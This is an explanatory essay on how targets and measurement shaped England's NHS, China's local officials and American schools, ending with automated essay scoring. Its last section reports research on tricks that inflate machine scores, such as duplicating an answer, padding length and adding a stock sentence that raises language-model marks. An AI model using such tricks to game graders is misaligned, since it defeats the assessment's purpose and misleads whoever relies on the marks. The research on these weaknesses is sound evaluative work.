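Historians and economists have since used the records, despite their flaws, to study the effects of the war. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin studied a later version of the system, in which a computer calculated a security score and rounded it to a grade that influenced bombing. Hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold were nearly alike, but one group was more likely to be bombed. By comparing the two groups, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased communist activity and weakened local government.

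### What legibility makes possible

In a passage quoted in Eliason's *Seeing Like a State*, Scott described the premodern state as "partially blind". It knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity, so its interventions were often crude and self-defeating. France once taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, which spared officials from measuring each building. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings, which did some harm to their health. But an official who instead estimates each family's wealth by eye can favour friends and take bribes, and a poor family has no figure to challenge the bill with.

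Public health depends on legibility too. A vaccination service has to know how many children live in a district before it can find those it has missed. Scott says a network of reporting hospitals helped the American disease-control agency identify new diseases, including AIDS, early enough to act. He also describes a map that Amsterdam's statistical office made in 1941 to show where the city's Jews lived, which helped the Nazis deport them. Officials could have used the same information to bring those people food. Knowing who lives where makes a government better able to help people and to harm them, so legal limits and the power to resist matter at least as much as the quality of the data.

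MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* argues that critics blame metrics for the faults of the managers who use them, and compares this to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The historian Jerry Muller, one of the best-known critics, largely agrees that measurement is not the problem. In a passage the article quotes, he objects instead to "metric fixation". The speedometer comparison is too generous to metrics, though, because a speedometer directly measures what a speed limit restricts, while a call centre's marks only stand in for good service. Drivers also rarely earn bonuses based on their speedometer readings.

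The better argument for metrics is that relying on people's discretion also leads to unequal treatment. The Oakland researchers could detect unequal treatment in traffic stops only because they had scored how respectful officers were. Before the rankings, law-school applicants could visit schools and talk to people who knew them, but this was easiest for those with money and lawyers in the family. Applicants with neither could learn from the rankings which schools employers respected, though not which would suit them best.

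## What happened when public services were run by targets?

Between 2001 and 2005, the British government rated every hospital in England by a small set of figures, mostly waiting times, and threatened the managers of the worst with dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar tax-funded health services and some of the same targets, but they published no such rankings and seldom punished failure. This contrast makes the National Health Service (NHS) an unusually good test of whether targets improve measured results at the expense of unmeasured ones. Waits in England fell sharply, but staff also altered records, moved delays to places where nobody counted them, and in some cases harmed patients.

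### Stars and dismissals

Organisations called trusts run the NHS's hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 each hospital trust received a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and ambulance trusts joined the scheme in 2002. The ratings depended mainly on a few key targets, and less on a longer list of other indicators. Nobody was supposed to have waited more than 12 months for a planned admission by March 2003, or more than nine months by March 2004. Emergency departments had to increase the share of patients who spent less than four hours there. Ambulances had to arrive within eight minutes for 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening.

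Trusts with three stars won more freedom from central control, while those with none faced public disgrace, as *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes. The health secretary called the first 12 zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper named the heads of nine zero-star hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Nurses at one such hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

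Reported waits soon improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody waiting for a planned admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

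The ambulance figures show that effort closely followed the penalties. The table gives how many of the 31 or 32 English ambulance trusts met each standard.

| Standard | Role in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 22 | 25 |
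| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Lesser indicator, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wales set the same eight-minute target as England, also for 2001. When its ambulance service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered the share of calls that had to be reached in time to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those targets too. Differences in how England and Wales classified calls were too small to matter, and the Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England. Scotland also reached fewer than 60% of such calls in time, but Wales is the fairer comparison because Scotland's deadline for meeting the target was several years later.

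### How staff met the rules

Some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood collected examples from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary committee. In most, staff followed the rule as written, but in a few they falsified the record.

| Rule | What staff did | Why it counted | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening calls in 8 minutes | Changed times of just over 8 minutes to just under | The trusts supplied their own times | Anyone relying on the figures |
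| The same | Allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns | The 75% applied to the whole area | Rural patients |
| See emergency patients within 4 hours | Kept them in ambulances outside the hospital | The wait inside had not begun | People who needed those ambulances |
| The same | Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured | Managers knew when this would be | Patients awaiting operations |
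| Admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | The patient was now in a "bed" | Patients left in hallways |
| Limit the wait for a first eye appointment | Cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments | Only first appointments had a target | At least 25 patients who lost their sight |

The pattern of recorded response times revealed that some ambulance trusts had altered them. In unaltered records, the number of responses per minute falls unevenly after the peak, with no particular change at eight minutes. Some trusts' records instead had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after. Inspectors used the number of calls crews reached in the eighth minute to predict how many they should have reached in the ninth, and in most of the suspicious trusts the recorded number was outside the likely range. About a third of trusts had altered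 times by hand.

These alterations were too small to explain the improvement. The inspectors estimated that they raised a trust's result by at most six percentage points, while performance had risen by up to 20 points. The London Ambulance Service went from reaching 40% of life-threatening calls in time to 75.1%.

Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled that each trust decided for itself which calls might be immediately life-threatening. The share classed this way ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. A trust could look better by classing a call as urgent only if an ambulance was nearby. Staff at many trusts alleged this, but inspectors found hard evidence only once. In 2006, auditors found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls, up to three years after inspectors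 had identified their trust as one of the worst offenders.

Emergency departments also reported shorter waits than their patients did. Officially, 96% of patients in 2004–05 spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of those surveyed said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients' answers confirmed that waits were getting shorter, but not that they were as short as the official figures showed.

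Bevan and Hood concluded that when figures show that a target has been met, a government cannot tell which of four things has happened. The service may be performing well, staff may have neglected something unmeasured, they may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the figures may be false. Better auditing could expose false figures, but it wouldn't detect neglect of something that nobody records.

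### Neglect at Stafford Hospital

The best-known case of such neglect happened at Stafford Hospital, which the Mid Staffordshire trust ran in the English Midlands. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the care patients received there from 2005 to 2009, and reported in 2010 and 2013. Patients and relatives told him that staff had left people in soiled bedding, put food and water out of their reach and ignored calls for help to get to the toilet.

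The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, reported in 2009 that doctors in the emergency department had to leave seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were about to reach the four-hour limit. The target made it more urgent to treat a sprained ankle after a wait of three hours and fifty minutes than a dangerous infection after one hour.

Francis nevertheless put the main blame on the trust's board, which had not listened to patients or staff and had tolerated poor standards. He thought the failure arose partly because the board put acceptable care behind meeting national waiting targets, balancing its budget, and winning foundation status, which would give the trust more independence. To save money, the board had cut staff on wards already short of nurses. Senior doctors had withdrawn from management, and outside bodies had each assumed somebody else was checking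 the quality of care. The trust won foundation status in 2008, while patients were still suffering.

This fits the multitask pay model, in which people neglect unrewarded work. But every English emergency department had the same four-hour target, so the target alone cannot explain why care failed at Stafford. Even without a target, a hospital with too few nurses would have struggled to wash and feed its patients.

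### Did care get worse across England?

In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and her co-authors compared how hospital waits changed in England and Scotland over the same years. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique, cancels out. They found that England's target regime reduced the proportion of waiting patients who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months. The effect appeared in both published and unpublished data, but its size differed, partly because Scotland's published figures left out many people who were waiting.

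Their follow-up, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), tested whether English hospitals had cut waits by diverting effort from other work. It found no evidence that less closely monitored services had shrunk or that patients had gone home in worse health. Steven Kelman and John Friedman found much the same for the four-hour target in emergency departments in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009). Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the diversion and gaming that critics had predicted.

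Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used individual patient records to study the same target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) begins with a spike in the number of patients who left emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. The researchers estimated how long patients would have stayed without the target by fitting a smooth curve to waits well away from the limit. They used the same method to estimate what treatment patients would have received and how many would have died without the target, then compared these estimates with what happened.

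Among the patients the target affected, waits were 19 minutes shorter and deaths within 30 days were 14% lower. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more people to the hospital, which cost money and may have been a way to end the measured wait. How the effects varied between patients and with crowding suggests that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. The estimates assume that outcomes would have followed the smooth curve without the target, which nobody can observe directly.

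By itself, a spike just below a limit is therefore poor evidence of cheating. The spike in ambulance records came largely from clerks changing numbers, but at least part of the spike in emergency departments came from doctors treating people sooner.

These studies make it unlikely that the targets damaged English health care as a whole, but they do not rule out cases like Stafford. National averages can hide one very bad hospital, and neither death rates nor counts of operations show that a patient went thirsty for an afternoon. The 25 patients who lost their sight were identified because one hospital recorded clinical incidents for all its patients. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), part of a debate in the *British Medical Journal*, answers no, although Bevan had documented much of the gaming himself. The evidence on waiting times supports him, but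 nobody has measured how much kindness or attention patients lost.

### The return of league tables

The government abolished star ratings after 2005, but in September 2025 it introduced quarterly league tables for hospital and ambulance trusts. NHS England, which oversees the service, scores each trust on a set of measures and places it in one of four segments, with the first the best. Its *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* describes this placement as automated, but the process applies fixed rules and so does not need AI. A separate ranking uses each trust's average score.

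Senior managers could lose some of their pay if their trusts persistently fail, according to the West Bridgford Wire, a local news site. No trust with a deficit can be placed higher than the third segment, as Healthcare Management reported in *Leagues tables mark 'new era of transparency and accountability', claims DHSC*, so a hospital with excellent care and an overspent budget gets a poor placing. These rules give boards a strong reason to put the budget first, as Stafford's board did.

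The tables also leave out a lot. Thea Stein, head of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, pointed out in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that they cannot include many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival. The King's Fund, another think tank, noted that a Manchester trust with ten hospitals has a single rank, which reveals little about the wait at any one of them. Star ratings had the same weakness. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

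NHS England has responded by increasing the number of measures for general hospital trusts from 23 to 35 for 2026–27, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Trusts may now gain less by concentrating on a few figures, but their ranks are also harder to understand. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (November 2026) examined the latest hospital results and found flaws in how the tables are built. It concluded that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent, according to a summary by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service.

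### Paying hospitals to shorten the list

A waiting list can shrink because patients receive treatment or because staff remove names from it. Some names should be removed, because a patient may have died, recovered, paid for private surgery or been listed twice, and calling in such a patient wastes an appointment. NHS staff call finding these entries "validation".

In 2025 the government began to pay trusts to remove more patients from their waiting lists. Trusts received £33 for each "clock stop", the point at which a patient's official wait ends, above an agreed baseline. The government also removed a cap that had limited payments to 5% of a trust's list, according to a *Guardian* report that Patient Safety Learning reproduced. One trust in Shropshire removed 14,148 patients and received about £460,000, which it said helped to correct errors left by an old data system (*Trust given £460k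 for slashing waiting lists*, a BBC report).

Nationally, the payments came to £32.5 million between April 2025 and March 2026. At £33 each, that would cover about 986,000 clock stops. The health department says it holds no central count of the names that validation removed, so the true number is unknown. These answers appear in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), a list that Stuart Andrew, an opposition MP, sent to the statistics regulator. By his count, MPs asked about removals 26 times in nine months and received full answers to only four narrow questions.

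Estimates of how much removals have reduced the list vary widely. Unreported removals are the difference between the actual new list and the total statisticians get by adding new cases to the old list and subtracting completed ones. After the health secretary credited the government with a fall of more than 260,000 in the list, researchers concluded that recent reductions were mainly due to unreported removals, according to HSJ, a trade journal. A Sky News analysis that Vibe 107.6 republished attributed nearly a fifth of the improvement under the Labour government to non-clinical activity.

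NHS England's official reply, *Derived unreported removals* (2026), reports that unreported removals have made up 14% of all removals since 2021, compared with 17% before the pandemic, so they are not a new tactic. It also shows that not every unreported removal is a patient who missed out on care. At least 73% of those in 2025 involved some hospital care, and many were treatments that a trust recorded too late for the monthly return.

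However, it does not settle how many people left the list untreated. Ministers have emphasised that more than 85% of removals are "completed pathways", but these include patients who died, declined treatment or missed an appointment, and those whose doctors decided not to treat them. On NHS England's figures, only about half of completed pathways ended because treatment had started. Some names removed by validation are also recorded as completed, so validation could have changed even if the share of unreported removals stayed steady. About 14.5 million entries left the list between April and November 2025, so a change of one percentage point in their make-up involves about 145,000 entries, more than half of the fall that the health secretary announced.

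The Office for Statistics Regulation told Andrew that the statistics meet its official standards but do not yet clearly separate people who received treatment from people removed without it. They also do not show how many people later went back on the list. The government says doctors oversee removals and patients should receive a letter, but it has published no figures on how often patients were removed by mistake.

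Under the payment, the trust can earn £33 when a clerk discovers that a patient has already had the operation, but nothing when a clerk discovers that a patient is getting worse and needs an earlier appointment.

NHS England lists the Federated Data Platform, its national data system, among the tools that support validation. The campaign group Foxglove (2026) has asked NHS England how many records each trust reviewed with the platform and how many patients each trust removed. NHS England calls these digital tools and does not mention AI, but language models that can read hospital letters could make such reviews much cheaper. If a clerk needs to check ten records at £3 each to find one removal, the trust keeps £3 of its £33. If software checks them for 5p each, the trust keeps £32.50, and searching the whole list repeatedly becomes worthwhile.

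### Box-ticking by phone in China

Digital measurement caused a different problem in China, where local officials spent time documenting their work that they could have spent doing it. Government departments had created large numbers of phone apps and chat groups through which these officials had to sign in, upload photographs of their work and collect points. In December 2023, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, China's internet regulator, issued guidelines against what it called "formalism at the fingertips". It told departments not to impose features such as check-ins, points rankings and minimum time online unless specific rules required them.

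The English targets could do good as well as harm, because a patient benefits when an ambulance arrives sooner, even if the crew hurried only to meet a target. The Chinese points mostly used up time, since a villager gains nothing when an official stays logged in to an app for longer. The guidelines amount to criticism of the state's own methods, which is strong evidence that the authorities consider the problem serious, but they don't show that it has diminished. If Beijing judged departments by how many apps they deleted, it would risk creating another points table.

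### When the English targets helped

The waiting targets did good in large part because they measured something close to what patients value. A shorter wait is a benefit in itself, and speed can also save lives. In a Scottish study that Bevan and Hamblin cite, only 6% of people whose hearts had stopped survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that faster ambulances could raise this to between 8% and 10%. But speed helped on both sides of the eight-minute target, and ambulance staff complained that if they arrived a second late and saved the patient, it still counted as a failure.

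Services were also very poor when the targets began. Long waits had persisted for about 40 years, and ordinary management could achieve a lot. Ambulance services in Essex, for example, changed their staffing and bought new vehicles. A trust starting from that position can improve the measured service a great deal before it has to take anything from its other services. This fits Neth's argument that a proxy does most harm where things are already going well. By the same reasoning, pushing an emergency department from 96% to 99% is likely to bring less benefit and more temptation to game the target.

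For a target to work, managers had to care about the result. Wales set the same ambulance target as England, but without serious consequences for missing it, and saw little improvement. Public embarrassment may have been enough to motivate managers, even without dismissals. In an American experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers published a report on the quality of some Wisconsin hospitals, gave others their results privately and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made the greatest efforts to improve, although they did not expect to lose patients and did not lose any. Fear of disgrace also gave English managers a reason to cheat, so it is hard to get the improvement without some gaming.

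A comparison of five countries attributed England's progress on waiting times to large increases in funding as well as to targets and strict management. Total funding does not explain why England did better than the rest of the United Kingdom, but managers who lack the staff to meet a target have few options besides gaming it or making cuts elsewhere. Stafford was cutting nurses while it was subject to the targets.

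Finally, people outside the trusts had to be able to check whether the improvement was real. For the English waiting targets, they could do this using patient surveys, death records and the pattern of ambulance times, though often only years later. The payments for shortening the waiting list meet fewer of these conditions. A patient benefits from leaving the list only if the entry was wrong or treatment has begun, and the published figures do not yet show how often either was true.

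## What did high-stakes testing do to schools, and what does automated scoring change?

Targets are riskier in schools than in emergency departments, because a shorter wait helps a patient whatever the hospital's motive, while a higher test score helps a pupil mainly if it reflects learning. American schools are unusually well studied because the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 attached penalties to test scores in every state. Researchers found that mathematics improved, but also that scores exaggerated what pupils knew, that schools passed over the weakest pupils and that some teachers cheated. States have since begun to use software to mark written answers, which makes writing cheaper to test and easier to test often.

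### How No Child Left Behind worked

Each state had to test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. The state chose its own tests, decided what score counted as proficient, and set a target for the share of pupils who reached that score. The target had to rise to 100% by 2014. Schools also had to meet it for particular groups, such as black pupils, poor pupils and pupils with disabilities, so a school with a good average could still miss the target if one group did badly.

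The penalties applied to schools that received federal money for poor pupils, and they grew each year a school missed its target. After two years the school had to let pupils transfer, and after three it had to offer free tutoring. Later the district might replace the staff, and eventually it could close the school or hand it to new managers. No state got all its pupils to proficiency. In 2015 Congress passed a new law that kept the annual tests but let states choose most of the consequences.

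### Less time for science and history

The simplest way to raise scores is to spend more time on the tested subjects. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2012) compared states where penalties tied to test scores were new with states that already had them. Elementary schools moved time from science and social studies to reading, but did not spend more time on the core subjects overall. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a Washington research group, 62% of school districts said they had increased the time for reading or maths in elementary schools, and about 44% said they had cut time for other subjects, lunch or breaks.

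Schools diverted effort here as the multitask pay model predicts, and nobody cheated. Some of the change may have been sensible, since a child who cannot read will not learn much history.

### The same children on an unfamiliar test

Teachers can also coach pupils for one particular test, for example by drilling its question formats. Scores then rise more than knowledge does, which researchers call score inflation. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for score inflation in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. In 1990 they gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's maths score in grades and months, so a score of 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade.

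| Test | Year | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, when it counted | 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test again, when it no longer counted | 1990 | 3.83 |

Scores on the new test recovered within three years, but by then pupils were doing worse on the old one. The old test used an earlier national sample, which made its scores slightly too high. With a correction for this, the median school scored 3.7 on the old test, six months below its score on the new test, the one that counted.

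To check whether pupils had simply not tried on a test with no consequences, the researchers gave one group a parallel version of the current test. These pupils scored almost exactly as they had for the district. Another group took a new test that covered the same material in other formats, including open-ended questions. They scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on the district's test, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty by trying the new test in other districts. The case for inflation is weaker in reading, where the median school did about as well on the old test as on the current one in 1990. These were also early results for one grade in one district.

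State test scores still tend to rise faster than scores on an independent test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of pupils in every state, usually every two years, and no school's rating depends on it. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that between 2009 and 2024, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Coaching may not explain the whole gap, because each state tests its own curriculum, which NAEP does not match exactly.

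### Pupils just below the pass mark

A school measured by its pass rate gets no credit for improving a pupil who still fails. If 52 of a school's 100 pupils are on course to pass and the target is 60, the school needs eight more passes, and the easiest way to get them is to help pupils who are a few marks short. Helping a child who is two years behind may do more good, but it will not raise this year's pass rate.

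*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) compared Chicago fifth-graders who took a test after it began to carry penalties with earlier fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores. Pupils in the middle made noticeable gains in reading and maths, both after No Child Left Behind and after a similar local reform in 1996. Roughly the bottom fifth of pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

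### Altered answer sheets

To detect teachers who changed their pupils' answers, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils had given the same unlikely string of answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives made cheating noticeably more common.

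Chicago then let Jacob and Levitt test the method by giving students in over 100 classrooms a second test under close supervision. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged as suspicious.

In 2011, Georgia state investigators reported cheating by staff on a larger scale in Atlanta. They found it at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 teachers and principals. Some staff had erased wrong answers and filled in right ones. In 2015, a jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

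### What pupils gained

The law did improve achievement in maths. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) also compared states that already had school accountability with states that did not, using NAEP scores, which schools had little reason to inflate. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade maths also improved, particularly among low achievers. Reading did not improve in either grade, even though elementary schools had spent more time on it.

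A better test of a school is how its pupils fare as adults. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed nearly 888,000 pupils who entered Texas high schools in the late 1990s, under a system that later served as a model for the federal law. Texas rated each school by the pass rate of its worst-performing group in its worst subject. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50% in 2000. The researchers compared year groups in the same school that faced different amounts of pressure as the requirement rose.

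The pressure had opposite effects on weak pupils in two kinds of school. The table compares pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade with similar pupils in year groups whose rating was safe.

| Later outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to the higher rating, "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
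| Earnings at age 25 | +$298 a year | −$748 a year |

A school at risk of the lowest rating typically had so many failing pupils that it could avoid that rating only by teaching many of them better. Pupils at these schools took more maths, which may be why they did better later. Schools close to a "Recognized" rating were smaller and richer, and often only a few failing pupils kept them from it. Such a school could remove these pupils from its pass rate by classifying them as needing special education. Its weak pupils were 2.4 percentage points more likely than others to be newly classified this way, when the usual rate was 2%. The long-term harm disappeared when the researchers accounted for special-education status, which suggests that the reclassified pupils got easier courses and learned less.

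This resembles the English waiting targets, which did the most good where services had been worst. It also complicates the Chicago finding, because weak pupils were the ones who gained in Texas. The Texas exam was fairly basic, so many of them could probably reach the pass mark. But the Texas study compares more pressure with less, so it cannot show how pupils would have done without ratings.

### How older software marked essays

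Most of these tests relied on multiple-choice questions, which machines could mark cheaply. Essays required paid markers, although developers have been trying to automate the job since the 1960s. Early scoring software predicted the mark a person would give an essay from features it could count, such as length, rare words and punctuation, and could not follow the essay's argument. Developers gave the software essays that people had already marked, and it found which of these features went with high marks.

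Automated scoring based on length and vocabulary can work well while pupils are writing for people, because good writers tend to write more and use a wider range of words. But adding long words to a bad essay does not make it good. In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. One commercial scoring engine gave a nonsense essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6.

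Later engines based on neural networks had similar trouble. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) cite a test in which duplicating the whole text changed the mark by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. They also tried such tricks on a system their own company had built with large language models, which marks short answers about teamwork and similar skills from 1 to 5. The average score in their sample was 3.11, and repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. Restating the question made answers 77% longer but barely changed scores, while off-topic answers scored much lower.

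One trick, adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental, did raise the average, to 3.28. Though the gain is small, a teacher could give the sentence to a whole class in a minute. Walsh and Ivan did not test combinations of such phrases, and their answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may differ for long essays.

### How closely language models agree with people

A language model can apply a written rubric to an essay without learning from thousands of marked examples first. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 18 freely downloadable models the official rubric for 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Human markers had scored the essays from 1 to 6. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

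kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This measure of agreement counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one. It gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Testing programmes usually require at least 0.70, and two human markers reached 0.745 on essays from this collection. The best downloadable model reached 0.604. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did as well as a second human marker, at 0.748, but the researchers tested it on only 50 essays, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

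The downloadable models shared two errors. They crowded their marks into the middle of the scale, so essays that people had given a 6 averaged 4.00 and those given a 1 averaged 2.15. A school that relied on such marks would give its best writers little reason to improve. The models' marks also depended much less on length than people's did. Length correlated at 0.73 with the human marks but typically at 0.42 with the models' marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that models depended less on length than people did and tended to mark more harshly. In Rangel and Davalos's tests, 12 of the 18 models were harsher than people, so harshness seems to depend on the model.

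Developers can correct the scale with a small set of human-marked essays, but the correction brings length back in. Rangel and Davalos give this example:

score = −6.91 + 0.57 × *m* + 1.39 × ln(*words*)

Here *m* is the average mark from the three best models, and the last term is the natural logarithm of the essay's length. With 100 human-marked essays used to set the formula and the grade boundaries, this method reached a kappa of 0.758, slightly above the figure for two human markers. Length alone reached 0.688. A 610-word essay that all three models marked as a 3 scored 3.68 under the formula, which earned it a 4. If its author doubled the length and the models still gave it a 3, the score would rise by 0.96 and the essay would earn a 5. The correction therefore brings the marks closer to those people give, but it also makes padding worthwhile again, at least once pupils work out how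 it operates.

Human marking is itself an unreliable standard. Estonia has two examiners mark each school-leaving essay, and in 2024 their marks for 8.5% of 7,672 essays were so far apart that a third examiner had to read them. Of the 96 pupils who appealed, 60% got a higher mark. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and tests language models on about 1,500 essays from Estonian trial exams. The models performed about as well as the human markers. Karjus and colleagues still want an examiner to be responsible for each final mark, partly because European Union law treats exam grading as a high-risk use of AI.

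### Marking errors in Texas and Massachusetts

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to mark written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. Developers designed it to reproduce the marks that people had given to thousands of earlier answers, so it is closer to the older kind of engine than to a chatbot. It marks every answer first, and people then mark at least a quarter of them, according to the Texas Education Agency. Texas gives each school a grade from A to F that depends largely on STAAR results, and a district risks a state takeover if one of its schools fails five years in a row, as The Texas Tribune explains.

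Schools soon complained about the number of zeros. The Dallas superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of pupils, depending on the grade, had scored zero on written answers. Officials replied that many pupils in the first round were retaking the test after a low score, and that the zeros went to answers that did not address the question. The agency's own evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, concluded that the marking was accurate, reliable and fair.

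In spring 2026 Texas schools asked people to re-mark 64,489 answers, up from 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in 2024. More than 13,300 scores went up, or about one for every five requests. Menchaca (2026) reported the surge in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, and Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) gives the breakdown. The computer had originally marked 58% of the answers whose scores rose, and people had marked the other 42%, although people mark only about a quarter of all answers. These figures cannot settle which makes more mistakes, because the computer sends human markers the answers it has difficulty scoring, and schools choose which marks to challenge.

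In Massachusetts in 2025, a technical fault caused an AI system to score about 1,400 of 750,000 essays wrongly, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). That is about 0.2% of the essays, or an average of roughly ten in each of the 145 affected districts, which would be easy to overlook. A third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores looked wrong. When a local official rescored one essay, it went from zero to six out of seven. The official then read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had taken points off pupils who quoted the text without quotation marks, according to the education company ClassCloud. The testing contractor corrected the scores by early August. The errors might have gone uncorrected if the teacher had not known what the pupils could do.

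### More essays or more tests?

Cheap marking could improve tests by making it affordable to replace multiple-choice questions with writing. Pupils can learn to eliminate wrong options without learning much else, but in an essay they have to make their own argument. Texas's redesigned test has more open-ended questions and fewer multiple-choice ones, and the automated scoring engine saves $15 million to $20 million a year in markers' pay, according to a summary on downes.ca. The state hired about 2,000 markers in 2024, down from 6,000 the year before. State law had already required fewer multiple-choice questions, so cheap marking helped to pay for the change but did not cause it. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes schools that have gone further and use AI to rate soft skills as well as academic ones.

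Cheap marking could also make testing constant. At the prices Rangel and Davalos report, marking 150 essays costs between 2 cents and $1.08, so a teacher could set a practice essay every day. CoGrader, which sells an essay grader tuned to the Texas test, says that more than 100,000 teachers trust its product and that its marks are within one point of the official ones for 98.3% of 1,764 answers, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026). Getting within one point is easier than it sounds because most essays get middling marks. In Rangel and Davalos's tests, even models with poor kappas did so for 82% to 95% of essays. But even a rough prediction of the official mark lets a pupil redraft an essay until the predicted mark goes up.

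It is uncertain whether that would teach good writing. The Austin Chronicle's *Can Confidence in the STAAR Test Get Any Lower?* (2024) quoted one Austin school trustee telling colleagues, "We need to learn how to play this game without believing in it." The closest experiment was on adults, who wrote longer captions and pasted in more text when they expected ChatGPT to judge them. But human markers also favour longer essays, so pupils might pad their essays less for a language model than for a tired examiner.

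So far the evidence favours the hopeful view, but only slightly. Texas pupils write more in their state test than they used to, and nobody has shown that automated marking has made their writing worse, though nobody has looked very hard. Most studies of agreement use essays that pupils wrote before they had any reason to tailor their writing to a machine, so they cannot show how pupils write once they have that reason. The handbook chapter *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) argues that test designers should plan for such effects from the beginning instead of validating the scores first and considering accountability later. Koretz's method would work here too. Researchers could give pupils in Texas an unfamiliar writing task, such as a letter to a landlord, and have people mark it. If STAAR essay marks kept rising while the letters got no better, pupils would be learning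 how to get higher marks from the engine.

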